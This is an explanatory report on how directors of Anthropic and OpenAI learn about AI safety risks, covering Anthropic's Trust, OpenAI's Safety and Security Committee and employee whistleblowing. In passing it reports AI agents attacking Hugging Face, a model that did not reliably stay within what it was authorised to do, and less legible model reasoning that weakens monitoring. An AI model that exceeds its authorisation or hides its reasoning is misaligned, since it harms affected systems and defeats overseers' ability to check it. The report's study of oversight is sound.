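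The directors whom the Trust elects attend board meetings and have the full rights of any director, including the right to inspect company records under section 220(d). But they are not the Trust's agents, and Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, said in 2024 that they owe the stockholders the same duties as other directors do. Neither 2023 account describes any obligation for them to report to the trustees. The announcement instead emphasized that the board would benefit from the trustees' expertise. Directors may well talk to the trustees who elected them, but careful ones would first ask which board papers they are free to share.

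Executives give the notice, answer the trustees' requests and write the papers that the Trust's directors read, so the information comes from management in all three cases. Only the right to request lets the trustees themselves ask for the evaluators' full report instead of its summary.

### When stockholders can change the Trust without the trustees

Anthropic called the Trust an experiment and wanted to be able to correct it. Morley and colleagues list three ways to materially change the Trust or its rights. The trustees and stockholders can agree on a change. The trustees and directors can also agree on one, but only until the Trust gains the power to elect a board majority, presumably because the trustees would then be influencing both sides. Finally, a large enough supermajority of stockholders can make a change without the trustees' consent.

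The company calls this last route a "failsafe" and explains it by saying that it is "rare to get something like this right on the first try". The required majorities rise as the Trust gains power, on the theory that by then there will be more experience, less need for adjustment and more at stake. The lawyers more frankly describe the failsafe as a safeguard for stockholders against the trustees' actions.

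In 2023 Anthropic did not say how large a supermajority it meant. AI Lab Watch found figures in the certificate in June 2024. Amending the certificate's provisions on the Trust required one of two kinds of stockholder vote and the approval of at least 75% of the board.

| Vote needed | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Either: founders' voting common stock | majority | 75% |
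| with Series A preferred stock (the earliest large investors) | majority | 50% |
| and the other voting preferred stock | majority | 75% |
| Or: all voting shares counted together, without Class T | 75% | 85% |

Under the first kind of vote, no change can pass without the support of most of the founders' stock. Under the second, outside investors could overrule the founders and the Trust together if they held enough votes. The board requirement protects the Trust only if it uses its power to elect directors. On a full board of five, 75% means four directors must approve a change. If the Trust has filled only one seat, the other four directors can outvote its director, but two directors voting together can block a change.

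It is less clear whether these figures cover everything. The lawyers wrote that the certificate, the Trust Agreement and the other key agreements all follow one harmonised amendment process, which would mean that stockholders could also rewrite the trustees' right to information in this way. But AI Lab Watch thought another clause in the certificate might stop the company from disempowering the Trust while the Trust's shares exist, and called that reading "crazy". loops, working from the 2026 version, found no provision that would let other stockholders override the Trust and inferred that the mechanism must be in the Trust Agreement. Neither AI Lab Watch nor loops writes as a corporate lawyer. Since Anthropic itself says that stockholders can make such changes, the safest conclusion is that they can, and that the certificate contains only some of the relevant rules.

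### "Maybe powerless"

The failsafe was the main target of the Trust's critics. In 2024 AI Lab Watch argued that the public information was consistent with the Trust being "quite subordinate to stockholders". Stockholders might never need to use their power, because trustees who knew about it could avoid doing anything to provoke them. The site had three complaints in particular:

- Anthropic had not published the Trust Agreement, so nobody outside could rule out other weaknesses in it, and the passage allowing stockholders to "enforce" the Trust sounded like a possible way to subvert it.
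- The thresholds were unknown, and a few large investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might hold enough shares to reach them.
- Anthropic had planned for the Trust to elect its first director in the autumn of 2023 but had not said whether it had done so.

The site also inferred from the secrecy that Anthropic would have published the details if they had looked good. It accepted that somebody might need to be able to step in if the trustees went astray, and was not asking for an all-powerful Trust.

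The inference was only partly right. The same author then obtained the certificate, which anyone could request from the State of Delaware, and found no major problems. The author called this "a small positive update", but thought the thresholds were "pretty low" until November 2025 and could not judge them after that without knowing who held which kinds of stock. The certificate excluded non-voting preferred stock from the count, which weakens the worry about Amazon and Google to the extent that they held such stock. The enforcement clause also has an innocent explanation, since a purpose trust needs someone who can enforce its terms against the trustees. How broadly stockholders could use the clause still depended on terms that Anthropic kept private.

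Anthropic's public answer was mostly the one it had given in 2023, that the structure was experimental, that it had to balance durability with flexibility, and that the company was "not yet ready to hold this out as an example to emulate". Defenders of the Trust pointed to the difficulty of amending it and to the reports that trustees received before model releases. Anthropic did not publish the Trust Agreement in response to its critics. On 22 October 2026, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, still described the Trust's terms as undisclosed. Four days later Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, and *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists the agreement among the exhibits.

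Later events have supported the complaint about appointments more than the others. The certificate gave the Trust a second board seat in July 2024 and a third that November, but the trustees were slow to fill them, and the number of trustees fell over the same period.

| Date | Trustees | Seats the Trust could fill | Directors it had elected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2023 | Bahl, Christiano, Matheny, Robinson, Shah | 1 | none |
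| End of 2024 | Bahl, Robinson, Shah | 3 | Jay Kreps |
| End of 2025 | Bahl, Fontaine, Robinson, Shah | 3 | Jay Kreps, Reed Hastings |

Kreps, who runs the software company Confluent, joined the board in May 2024, and Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, joined a year later. Matheny and Christiano had left the Trust by mid-2024, and Richard Fontaine, a national security specialist, joined it in 2025. More than a year after gaining the right to elect a majority of the board, the Trust had still not done so, though nothing in the certificate prevented it. Anthropic had promised a majority within four years, so it had not broken its word, but the Trust's power over the board was only formal for most of this period.

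Critics also objected that after Christiano left, no trustee had technical expertise in AI. Such expertise helps trustees use their right to information, because they can only ask a useful question about a test if they know that it exists and roughly how it could go wrong. However, the trustees were experienced at running organisations and could have used their right to resources to seek advice.

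In January 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Bahl and Robinson had finished their terms and that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, had joined the Trust. Shah said the departing trustees had helped to build it "from the ground up", including by appointing Kreps and Hastings. Bahl and Robinson both praised the company's commitment to safety, but they did so in its own announcement and did not mention anything they had asked for or received, so their remarks are weak evidence about whether the information rights worked.

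### If the trustees heard of a worse result

Suppose that in December 2025 Anthropic is days from releasing a model. The board paper reports that the model refused 98 of 100 requests for help with a biological weapon. An engineer tells one of the trustees that in a later run, with more persistent testers, it refused only 81. (The case is invented.)

The notice provisions would not help, because nobody is selling the company or handing over the model. The trustees would write to the company under their information agreement and ask for the reports on both runs, the transcripts of the 19 failures, and the paper that went to the board. The grounds for refusal that the lawyers mention don't seem to apply, since the documents contain no customer data and already exist. The company could more easily refuse to repeat the test with outside testers, because that would be too costly. It might also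 cite a ground the lawyers did not mention, such as the danger of circulating biological details. If it delayed, the trustees could go to court, but the launch would probably come first.

The trustees would do better to call Kreps and Hastings the same day. Either director could demand both reports under section 220(d) and ask the chief executive, Dario Amodei, in front of the board why the paper gave only the first result. There might be an innocent explanation, such as the paper going out before the second run finished or the testers counting answers that appear in any textbook. To judge the explanation, the directors and trustees would need someone who understood the test and did not report to the executives whose paper was in question.

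If the answer did not satisfy Kreps and Hastings, they would have two of the board's five votes and would need the support of Amodei, his sister Daniela, who is the company's president, or Yasmin Razavi, the investors' director, to delay the release. The trustees could change the balance of votes by filling the third seat, which had been theirs since November 2024. A board majority could postpone the launch, order a new test or replace the chief executive. The trustees cannot dismiss him themselves, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* (2026) finds the same limit in the later prospectus. The trustees could also remove Kreps or Hastings for declining to act, but a successor would owe the company the same duties and would have to start by reading the same papers.

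## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, 2024 to 2026

Whereas Anthropic gave outsiders the power to choose directors, OpenAI's new board asked a few of its own directors to follow safety more closely than the rest could. Their Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has taken three forms since May 2024, and by the end of 2025 it had the power to stop OpenAI from releasing a model. It is much harder to establish how much the committee knows when it decides whether to use that power.

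### From advice to a veto

OpenAI (2024) announced the first version of the committee on 28 May 2024. Taylor chaired it, and the other directors were D'Angelo, Altman and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command, joined in June. Five senior employees were also members, including the chief scientist and the heads of preparedness, safety systems and security. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board, and its first task was to review OpenAI's safety processes within 90 days.

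The committee brought directors together with the people responsible for the tests, an arrangement the 2023 board never had. But Altman was also a member, and the five employees on the committee worked for him. A head of preparedness who thought a launch was reckless would have had to tell the directors so in front of Altman.

In September 2024 Altman left the committee. Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair, and the other members were D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman. Management was to brief them on safety evaluations of major models, and together with the full board they could delay a launch until management had dealt with their concerns. *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* (Morris, 2024) reports that the change seemed to be a response to worries about conflicts of interest. OpenAI's tax filing for 2024 describes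 the committee it formed that May as "independent", but it was not independent until September.

The committee gained independence but lost its technical staff members, so it came to depend on management's briefings. Kolter partly made up for this loss. He had worked in machine learning for two decades and could probably tell when a briefing had left out something important.

### What the attorneys general secured

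The third form came out of OpenAI's plan to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, which would make raising money easier. The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the plan for about a year and let it go ahead in late October 2025 on conditions. OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding with California, and Delaware issued a statement of no objection. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of OpenAI's critics whose report lawyers at two advocacy groups signed, counts 20 concessions in the two documents. These matter most for what directors know and what they can do about it:

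- In safety and security decisions, the directors of the business, OpenAI Group PBC, must consider only the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They must ignore stockholders' financial interests.
- The SSC is a committee of the nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. It oversees the business's safety practices, has a contractual right of approval, and can require safeguards or halt a release.
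- The committee's chair sits only on the nonprofit's board but may observe the meetings of the business's board.
- Within a year, at least one more director must serve only on the nonprofit's board.
- The business must give the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge.
- The business must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year.

Public benefit corporations usually let directors weigh profit against other interests, but the mission rule does not. If testers want three more months with a model that is ready to earn billions of dollars, OpenAI directors who treat the delay as a safety matter may not consider the lost revenue. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI has not publicly described which decisions count as safety matters.

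Financial considerations can also enter decisions through the mission. In a December 2026 memo that made revenue OpenAI's most important business metric, Brockman argued that revenue helps pay for the research and computing that make AI cheaper and more widely available, according to Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads*. A director who agrees could vote for an early launch purely on mission grounds, and an outsider could not distinguish this from a vote for profit.

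Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the rule because of its safety incidents in 2026. This inference is weak because safeguards can fail even if the directors never had to choose between safety and money.

The observer seat matters because Kolter is a director of the parent only. The California memorandum gives him "full observation rights". *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) described these as the right to attend all of the business's board meetings and to see what its board receives about AI safety decisions. But if management has shortened a paper for the board, Kolter gets the shortened version. The other three members of his committee were also directors of the business, so, unlike him, they could inspect its records themselves.

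Kolter told O'Brien that the agreements largely confirmed powers his committee already had. The bigger change was that OpenAI could no longer take those powers away as easily. The board had created them itself in 2024 and presumably could have withdrawn them by a vote. Since October 2025, OpenAI has been obliged to two state officials to keep them in place. The officials' offices meet OpenAI's leaders regularly, and the officials can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense. But as of September 2026, OpenAI had published neither the contract containing the approval right nor the board resolution defining the committee's authority, so outsiders know the powers only from the summary in the agreements.

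### How a test result reaches the committee

Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks dangerous abilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. Several people or groups handle a test result before it reaches the committee.

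| Stage | What goes forward | Where a warning can shrink or stop |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators run automated tests | Scores, compared with levels OpenAI set in advance | Weak elicitation gives a low score, and every later reader starts from it |
| Staff compile a Capabilities Report | The results and any "noteworthy observations" about how to interpret them | The writers choose which doubts are noteworthy |
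| The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, reviews the report | A finding on whether the model has crossed a threshold | If the scores are low enough, the group can recommend no further action |
| For a model over a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report | The safeguards, how well they work and the risk that remains | The same group judges whether the safeguards are sufficient |
| Executives make the decision | Approval or rejection of the group's recommendation | They can overrule the group |
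| The SSC oversees the decision | Acceptance, questions, a demand for safeguards or a halt | It comes last, after everyone else has framed the question |

The review of the hypothetical model that scored 31 on practice break-ins, against a limit of 50, would probably stop at the advisory group. The group would learn of the evaluators' doubts about that score only if the Capabilities Report included them. OpenAI's policy allows for such doubts by treating any one-time attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound on what the model can do. The group could order a "deep dive", with human experts or outside testers, or decide that 31 was low enough. In the second case, the committee might hear only that the model was below the threshold.

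A result over the threshold is harder to overlook. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, an unreleased model. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests and some expert assessments. On 1 September it confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra*. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

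The framework called for a halt to further development of a Critical cyber model until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but had last updated it in April 2025. On 18 August, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that Astra and its agents' attack on the AI platform Hugging Face had made stronger safeguards more urgent. By then it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Not For Private Gain credits OpenAI with pausing some of its training and testing, but complains that the company improvised the safeguards for Astra. Because the published framework contained no standard for a Critical model, any director reviewing the launch would have had to judge both management's evidence and the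 standard it should meet.

The main text of the framework gives the committee "oversight" of executives' decisions but does not list the documents it must receive. Any employee may ask for a summary of the test results and the advisory group's recommendation, within limits for highly sensitive information, so the committee presumably gets at least these. The later documents are not much more specific. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, again gives the committee oversight of decisions that it may review with the advisory group. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to comply with California and EU law, has the legal department manage changes to that policy and present material ones to the committee "for oversight".

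The timing is also a weakness. Most of the steps in the table happen shortly before a release, though OpenAI can test a model partway through development if it expects severe risks. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argued that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. If the committee received those documents, it could learn about a model's dangers while OpenAI was still training it.

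### What the committee has done with its powers

In November 2025 Kolter declined to tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings were confidential. However, on 12 May 2026 he testified at the *Musk v. Altman* trial that there had been "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said that on many other occasions the committee had asked for information or more data before its final review, and that this had also delayed a model. He added that nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

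His testimony is the best evidence that the committee is more than a formality. It suggests that members do not simply accept the first papers they receive, which is an improvement on the 2023 board. Requesting data is probably more useful to them than a formal veto, because it can reveal caveats missing from the summary.

There is no public account of which models the committee delayed, for how long or why, so the two delays could have lasted hours or months. Outsiders also don't know how many releases the committee reviewed, so they can't tell whether it intervenes often. Kolter was describing his own committee, although under oath. The absence of pushback might mean that executives respect the committee, or that it has not yet asked them to give up much.

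The testimony predates the decision to release GPT-6 Astra, and it is unclear what part the committee played in that decision. In its *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, OpenAI said it had significantly strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions by the model. The committee had the power to halt the launch and evidently did not use it. It may have spent weeks questioning the evidence, or it may have had one short briefing.

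Later that month, Reuters reported, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do. It is also unclear whether the committee asked for this, approved it or heard about it afterwards. Kolter testified four months earlier, so the decision cannot be one of the two delays he mentioned. Executives may well have acted on their own, which would reflect well on them but would not be evidence about the committee. By December OpenAI had launched another version, GPT-6.2 Astra.

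### Part-time directors and borrowed staff

The committee's members are part-time directors, and several have demanding jobs elsewhere. They could make up for this with staff, as Nathan Calvin of the AI policy nonprofit Encode pointed out in 2025. He told O'Brien that he was "cautiously optimistic" about the committee, particularly if it could hire people.

In September 2026, a Not For Private Gain report that Calvin co-signed found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the business. The nonprofit had hired people to make grants and run its operations, but it had no chief executive. At the trial, Taylor called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and described the business as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about safety researchers. A committee can oversee a laboratory without having its own, but it needs someone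 with the time to read the full Capabilities Reports.

The agreements only partly solve this problem. If the business lends employees to the committee, they may go back to working for the executives whose decisions they have just examined. It would be more useful for the committee to hire two or three people whom only it could dismiss, especially if they could attend the advisory group's meetings. OpenAI's agreement to provide staff and support is not public, so it may have made such an arrangement.

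The two boards also have almost the same members. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment from autumn 2026, nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors also sit on the board of the business. They include David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined in July 2026 and whose companies are OpenAI customers. The assessment also lists D'Angelo, a committee member, among the OpenAI insiders with a personal stake in Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the agreements.

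This overlap lets the nonprofit's directors hear about the business at first hand and inspect its records. But if the committee wanted to halt a launch that the business's board supported, most of the committee's members would be opposing a decision they had helped make. The agreements require directors who sit on both boards to take yearly training in their duties to each, delivered by the business's own compliance chief and outside lawyers.

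OpenAI's strongest reply so far is the appointment of Paul Christiano, which the OpenAI Foundation announced on 9 September 2026. Christiano led research on aligning AI with human intentions at OpenAI until 2021 and was later one of Anthropic's first trustees. He joined the committee and, like Kolter, became a non-voting observer on the business's board. His appointment met the requirement for a second nonprofit-only director about six weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card* calls the appointment the bare minimum, made for public relations while OpenAI was under criticism for its safety record.

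The timing may well have been convenient, but Christiano was an odd choice for a company that only wanted reassurance. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he wrote that there was a meaningful risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI "in the very near term", and that he did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. He also wrote that he was neither endorsing nor criticising OpenAI's safety practices by joining, and that people should judge AI developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify.

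Two of the committee's members, Christiano and Kolter, can read an evaluation report critically and have no duties to the business's stockholders. This partly answers the doubts about the committee's expertise and independence. It does less to address the shortage of time, since Christiano also works as a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests AI models. To avoid a conflict, he will recuse himself in that role from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. If the other members from 2025 have stayed, three of the committee's five members still sit on both boards.

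People inside the company have also started to take complaints to the committee. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed, addressed their letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* to the committee and two other bodies.

### The missing annual report

OpenAI completed its restructuring in late October 2025, so its first annual report on the mission should have appeared around October 2026. It does not seem to have been published by December. The agreements require a public report that demonstrates progress towards the mission, but OpenAI could probably meet that requirement with a report that hardly mentions the committee.

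Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose details about the committee, including when it has used its powers, what resources it has and how the company told it about safety incidents. Some of this is sensitive, because a description of a model's weaknesses could help attackers and directors may speak more freely if their discussions stay private. But OpenAI could safely publish how many launches the committee reviewed, how many it delayed and for how long, and whether it read the full Capabilities Reports or summaries.

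OpenAI plans to sell shares to the public in 2027, which may change the committee's position again. The coalition has asked OpenAI to confirm that the committee's contractual rights will survive the sale.

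## Employees who take safety concerns to directors

In October 2026, researchers wrote to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, trying to use the main route to directors that does not run through management. Engineers who test a model know if a second run went badly or if someone cut a caveat from the summary. Outside testers usually stay for a few weeks and see only what the company agrees to show them, while employees are there all year. Employees can also tell directors which records to request under section 220(d).

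Several things discourage employees from taking safety concerns to directors. Their contracts oblige them to keep company secrets, and a worrying test result is usually a secret. Directors are entitled to know the company's secrets, so in principle this should not stop anyone from telling them, but an engineer without a lawyer may not want to rely on that. Much of employees' pay comes as shares, and they would lose some of these if the company dismissed them. Many have never met a director and don't know which one to write to, or whether the message would get back to their boss. Even Sutskever, who sat on OpenAI's board, sent his 2023 memo as a disappearing email.

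The review that followed Altman's return did not make it much easier for employees to raise concerns. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* cites a *Washington Post* report that employees had no way to share information confidentially with the investigators.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner's security memo

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. In April 2024, OpenAI fired him and a colleague, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking confidential information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. The firings followed an internal investigation, though Silicon UK noted that it was unclear what the two had allegedly leaked.

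*OpenAI #8*, by the blogger thezvi, summarises the account Aschenbrenner gave that June. In his account, he wrote a memo about OpenAI's cybersecurity, which he thought was terrible, and the company did not respond. After a major security incident, he shared the memo with the board. OpenAI admonished him for this, then looked for a reason to fire him and settled on a leak of information that he says was not confidential. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, in The Free Press Journal, reports that he described the leaked material as a harmless brainstorming document he had shared with three outside researchers.

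OpenAI told *The New York Times* in July 2024 that it appreciated the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised and that they had not led to his dismissal. This does not address his complaint, which rests on his word, that the company rebuked him for going to the board. The alleged rebuke matters more here than the dismissal. A company can have several reasons for dismissing someone, but it is hard to think of a good reason to admonish an employee for telling directors that the company protects its secrets badly. If OpenAI did rebuke him, colleagues who heard of it would have learned not to take concerns to directors, even if the company later fired him over an unrelated leak.

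### Exit agreements and the "Right to Warn"

Former employees can't be dismissed, so they ought to be good sources for directors. But OpenAI's exit agreements discouraged them from criticising the company. Vox reported in May 2024 that departing staff who refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage OpenAI risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left that April because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as AI approached human abilities. According to Transformer, he said he gave up his equity so that he could criticise the company later.

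Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares, that he had not known about the clause and that it embarrassed him. Vox then published corporate documents that contained similar provisions and bore his signature, though chief executives often sign documents they have not read closely. OpenAI dropped the terms within days and released most former employees from them. The agreements barred public criticism, not private conversations with directors, but someone who could lose a fortune over an ambiguous remark had good reason to stay silent with everyone.

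On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked AI companies to provide a "verifiably anonymous" way to raise risks with the company's board, regulators and an independent expert organisation, and not to retaliate against people who went public after other channels had failed. The Verge Today quotes them as saying that some of them "reasonably fear various forms of retaliation". Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report crimes, but many of the dangers that worried the signatories involved nothing illegal.

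OpenAI answered that it already had an anonymous hotline and a Safety and Security Committee, of which Altman was then a member. The hotline was closer to what the signatories had requested, but they wanted anonymity that staff could verify for themselves.

### How Anthropic handles a report

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the company's own set of rules for testing its models and guarding against their dangers. Employees who think that the company has broken these rules can use a special procedure:

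1. An employee who is unsure whether something counts as a breach can first make an informal inquiry. Anthropic added this option in February 2026 and published it in March.
2. The employee files a report, anonymously if they wish, through a system run by an outside company, NAVEX. They can do so from a personal device or after leaving Anthropic. The system issues a password, so the employee can log in again later to answer questions without giving a name.
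3. The report goes to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy and has to track and investigate it.
4. If the report is about the officer's own conduct, it goes to one or more directors instead.
5. If the investigation confirms a breach, Anthropic takes corrective action and documents it. The officer regularly updates the board on substantial cases and overall trends.

The rules about the officer and the board come from the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) notes that Anthropic wrote the procedure for its employees and board members, but that research partners and outside evaluators also seem able to use it.

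Directors receive a report directly when it accuses the officer. Otherwise they hear about it later from the officer, who decides which cases are substantial. Two founders of Anthropic held the post in 2024, Sam McCandlish and then Jared Kaplan. An employee who distrusted the officer could also go to the board, but the director responsible for such reports that year was Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister. A complaint about the chief executive would therefore have gone to her or to another of his co-founders. Kreps, whom the Trust had elected to the board that May, would have been a better choice. Anthropic may have changed the arrangement since.

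AIWI also points out that the procedure is not a complete whistleblowing policy, because Anthropic handles other misconduct under policies it had not published. The procedure covers breaches of the scaling policy, so the engineer in the earlier example, who knew that a model had refused only 81 of 100 dangerous requests, would have to work out whether a one-sided board paper broke that policy. When Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, it also changed what staff could report. Anthropic lists two other channels for safety concerns, an emergency alert system and a forum for suggesting improvements. Neither appears, from the company's description, to be anonymous by design. Even an anonymous channel would give little protection to an engineer on a team of four if nobody else could have known about the result.

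OpenAI's published channel is broader. Its Raising Concerns Policy, made public in October 2024, covers breaches of the law and of company policy in general, and the *Preparedness Framework* tells employees to use it for suspected breaches of that framework too. Staff can report anonymously through the hotline. It is less clear when a director would hear of a report. In a 2024 letter published by the Office of Senator Schatz, a group of senators asked the company to describe its whistleblower channels "and to whom those channels report". OpenAI's staff do have an obvious group of directors to write to, the Safety and Security Committee, whose members Kolter and Christiano could understand a technical complaint.

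### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three people who worked on safety. Tomek Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks. METR had investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, and Mikita Balesni had also worked on that investigation. Balesni studied whether models secretly act against their developers' wishes. Jasmine Wang co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

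All three had been arguing inside the company for monitorability. Recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and reading it is one of the best ways to catch a misbehaving model. In the summer of 2026, people at several AI companies discussed designs that would reason for longer but write less of it down. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. According to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, Balesni posted a link to it in a company chat channel whose two dozen members included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal. Balesni said he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive before he lost his job, and that he gave Greenblatt a version without company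 secrets after OpenAI authorised the two to speak. The director's name and response are not public.

The news site The Information reported on 1 September that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused". OpenAI began looking for the leaker, and its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Some of them had switched on disappearing messages in chats with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. A week later OpenAI called them to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and fired them.

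They say they received no written explanation. The reasons below are what they say they heard, based on their comments to The Wall Street Journal and on posts reported by The Indian Express (2026) and KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

| | Reason OpenAI gave, by their account | Their reply | What OpenAI's spokeswoman said |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR, and his use of "unsanctioned channels" | Talking to METR was his job, and disappearing messages are normal security practice | OpenAI had not approved Signal, but its use was not the sole reason |
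| Balesni | He talked too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared company secrets | The same |
| Wang | She repeatedly opened an executive's email | OpenAI gave her the access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked; she opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it | OpenAI had no problem with the access itself |

A week after the dismissals, Korbak and colleagues sent their letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They wrote that if conduct that was normal a month earlier could now get people dismissed, everyone at OpenAI was "left guessing where the line is". They asked the company to spell out how employees may work with outside safety organisations, to keep its promise to let outside evaluators work inside OpenAI, and to preserve its ability to monitor its models. They also mentioned a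 rumour about "a shared board-level memo", which they said nobody had raised with them. The phrase could mean that someone suspected them of passing a board paper to outsiders. Good evidence of that would give OpenAI a much stronger case than anything in the table, but the company has not said it has any.

OpenAI's research leaders replied publicly on 9 October, in a note that The Indian Express printed in full. They said a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. They also said the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out" and that the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They agreed with the researchers about monitorability and said contracts with outside assessors were nearly ready. OpenAI told NPR, whose report KJZZ carried,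 that all three had violated policies more than once and that the problem extended beyond their work with an outside evaluator, but it gave no examples.

The committee does not seem to have replied publicly by December. The letter was addressed to directors and concerned a decision by management, but the public reply came from management. The committee may have reviewed the case privately, and it could hardly discuss three people's employment in public. But it could have announced, without disclosing anything confidential, that its members had read the investigation file themselves or that any employee was free to write to them.

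On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns, and set a deadline of 13 November. OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply. Citing *The New York Times*, they wrote that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly answered that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If the account is accurate, the two employees took their concern to the people they were supposed to, and it went no further than those executives.

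### Pretext or leak?

Korbak believes OpenAI fired him because he had warned for months that it was losing the ability to monitor its models. The lack of written reasons supports his account a little, as does the case of Wang, who says OpenAI fired her for something its spokeswoman later said was not a problem. Korbak and Balesni had also worked on an investigation that embarrassed the company.

But OpenAI was investigating a real leak about one of its most valuable secrets. It suspected Greenblatt, who denies being the source, and found that employees had been exchanging disappearing messages with him. Such messages are common among people who care about security, but they also destroy evidence that might have cleared the senders. The Free Press Journal reports that a Saudi national had been arrested weeks earlier for allegedly bugging OpenAI's meeting rooms, which gave the company another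 reason to be nervous. Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR, but in November it chose METR as one of four outside assessors, although on narrower terms than METR had proposed.

OpenAI may well have had grounds for at least one of the three dismissals, but outsiders can't tell without seeing its evidence. Other employees can't see it either, so the dismissals affect them the same way whether or not they were justified. Korbak told The Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outside organisations.

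The new assessors may not be much of an alternative for these employees. Apollo Research, one of the four, can speak freely with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to more people. That helps an assessor who already knows whom to ask for, but an engineer who wants to pass on a warning quietly would be better off writing to Kolter.

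### Why the successes don't show

All of these cases come from OpenAI, and nearly all of them end with somebody leaving the company. The public record would look much the same even if most warnings worked, because an employee whose message led a director to delay a launch has little reason to call a reporter, and the director would want to protect the source. Some of the committee's requests for more data, which Kolter described in court, may have started with a worried engineer. Employees who kept quiet because they were afraid are also missing from the record, so the hidden cases aren't necessarily mostly successes.

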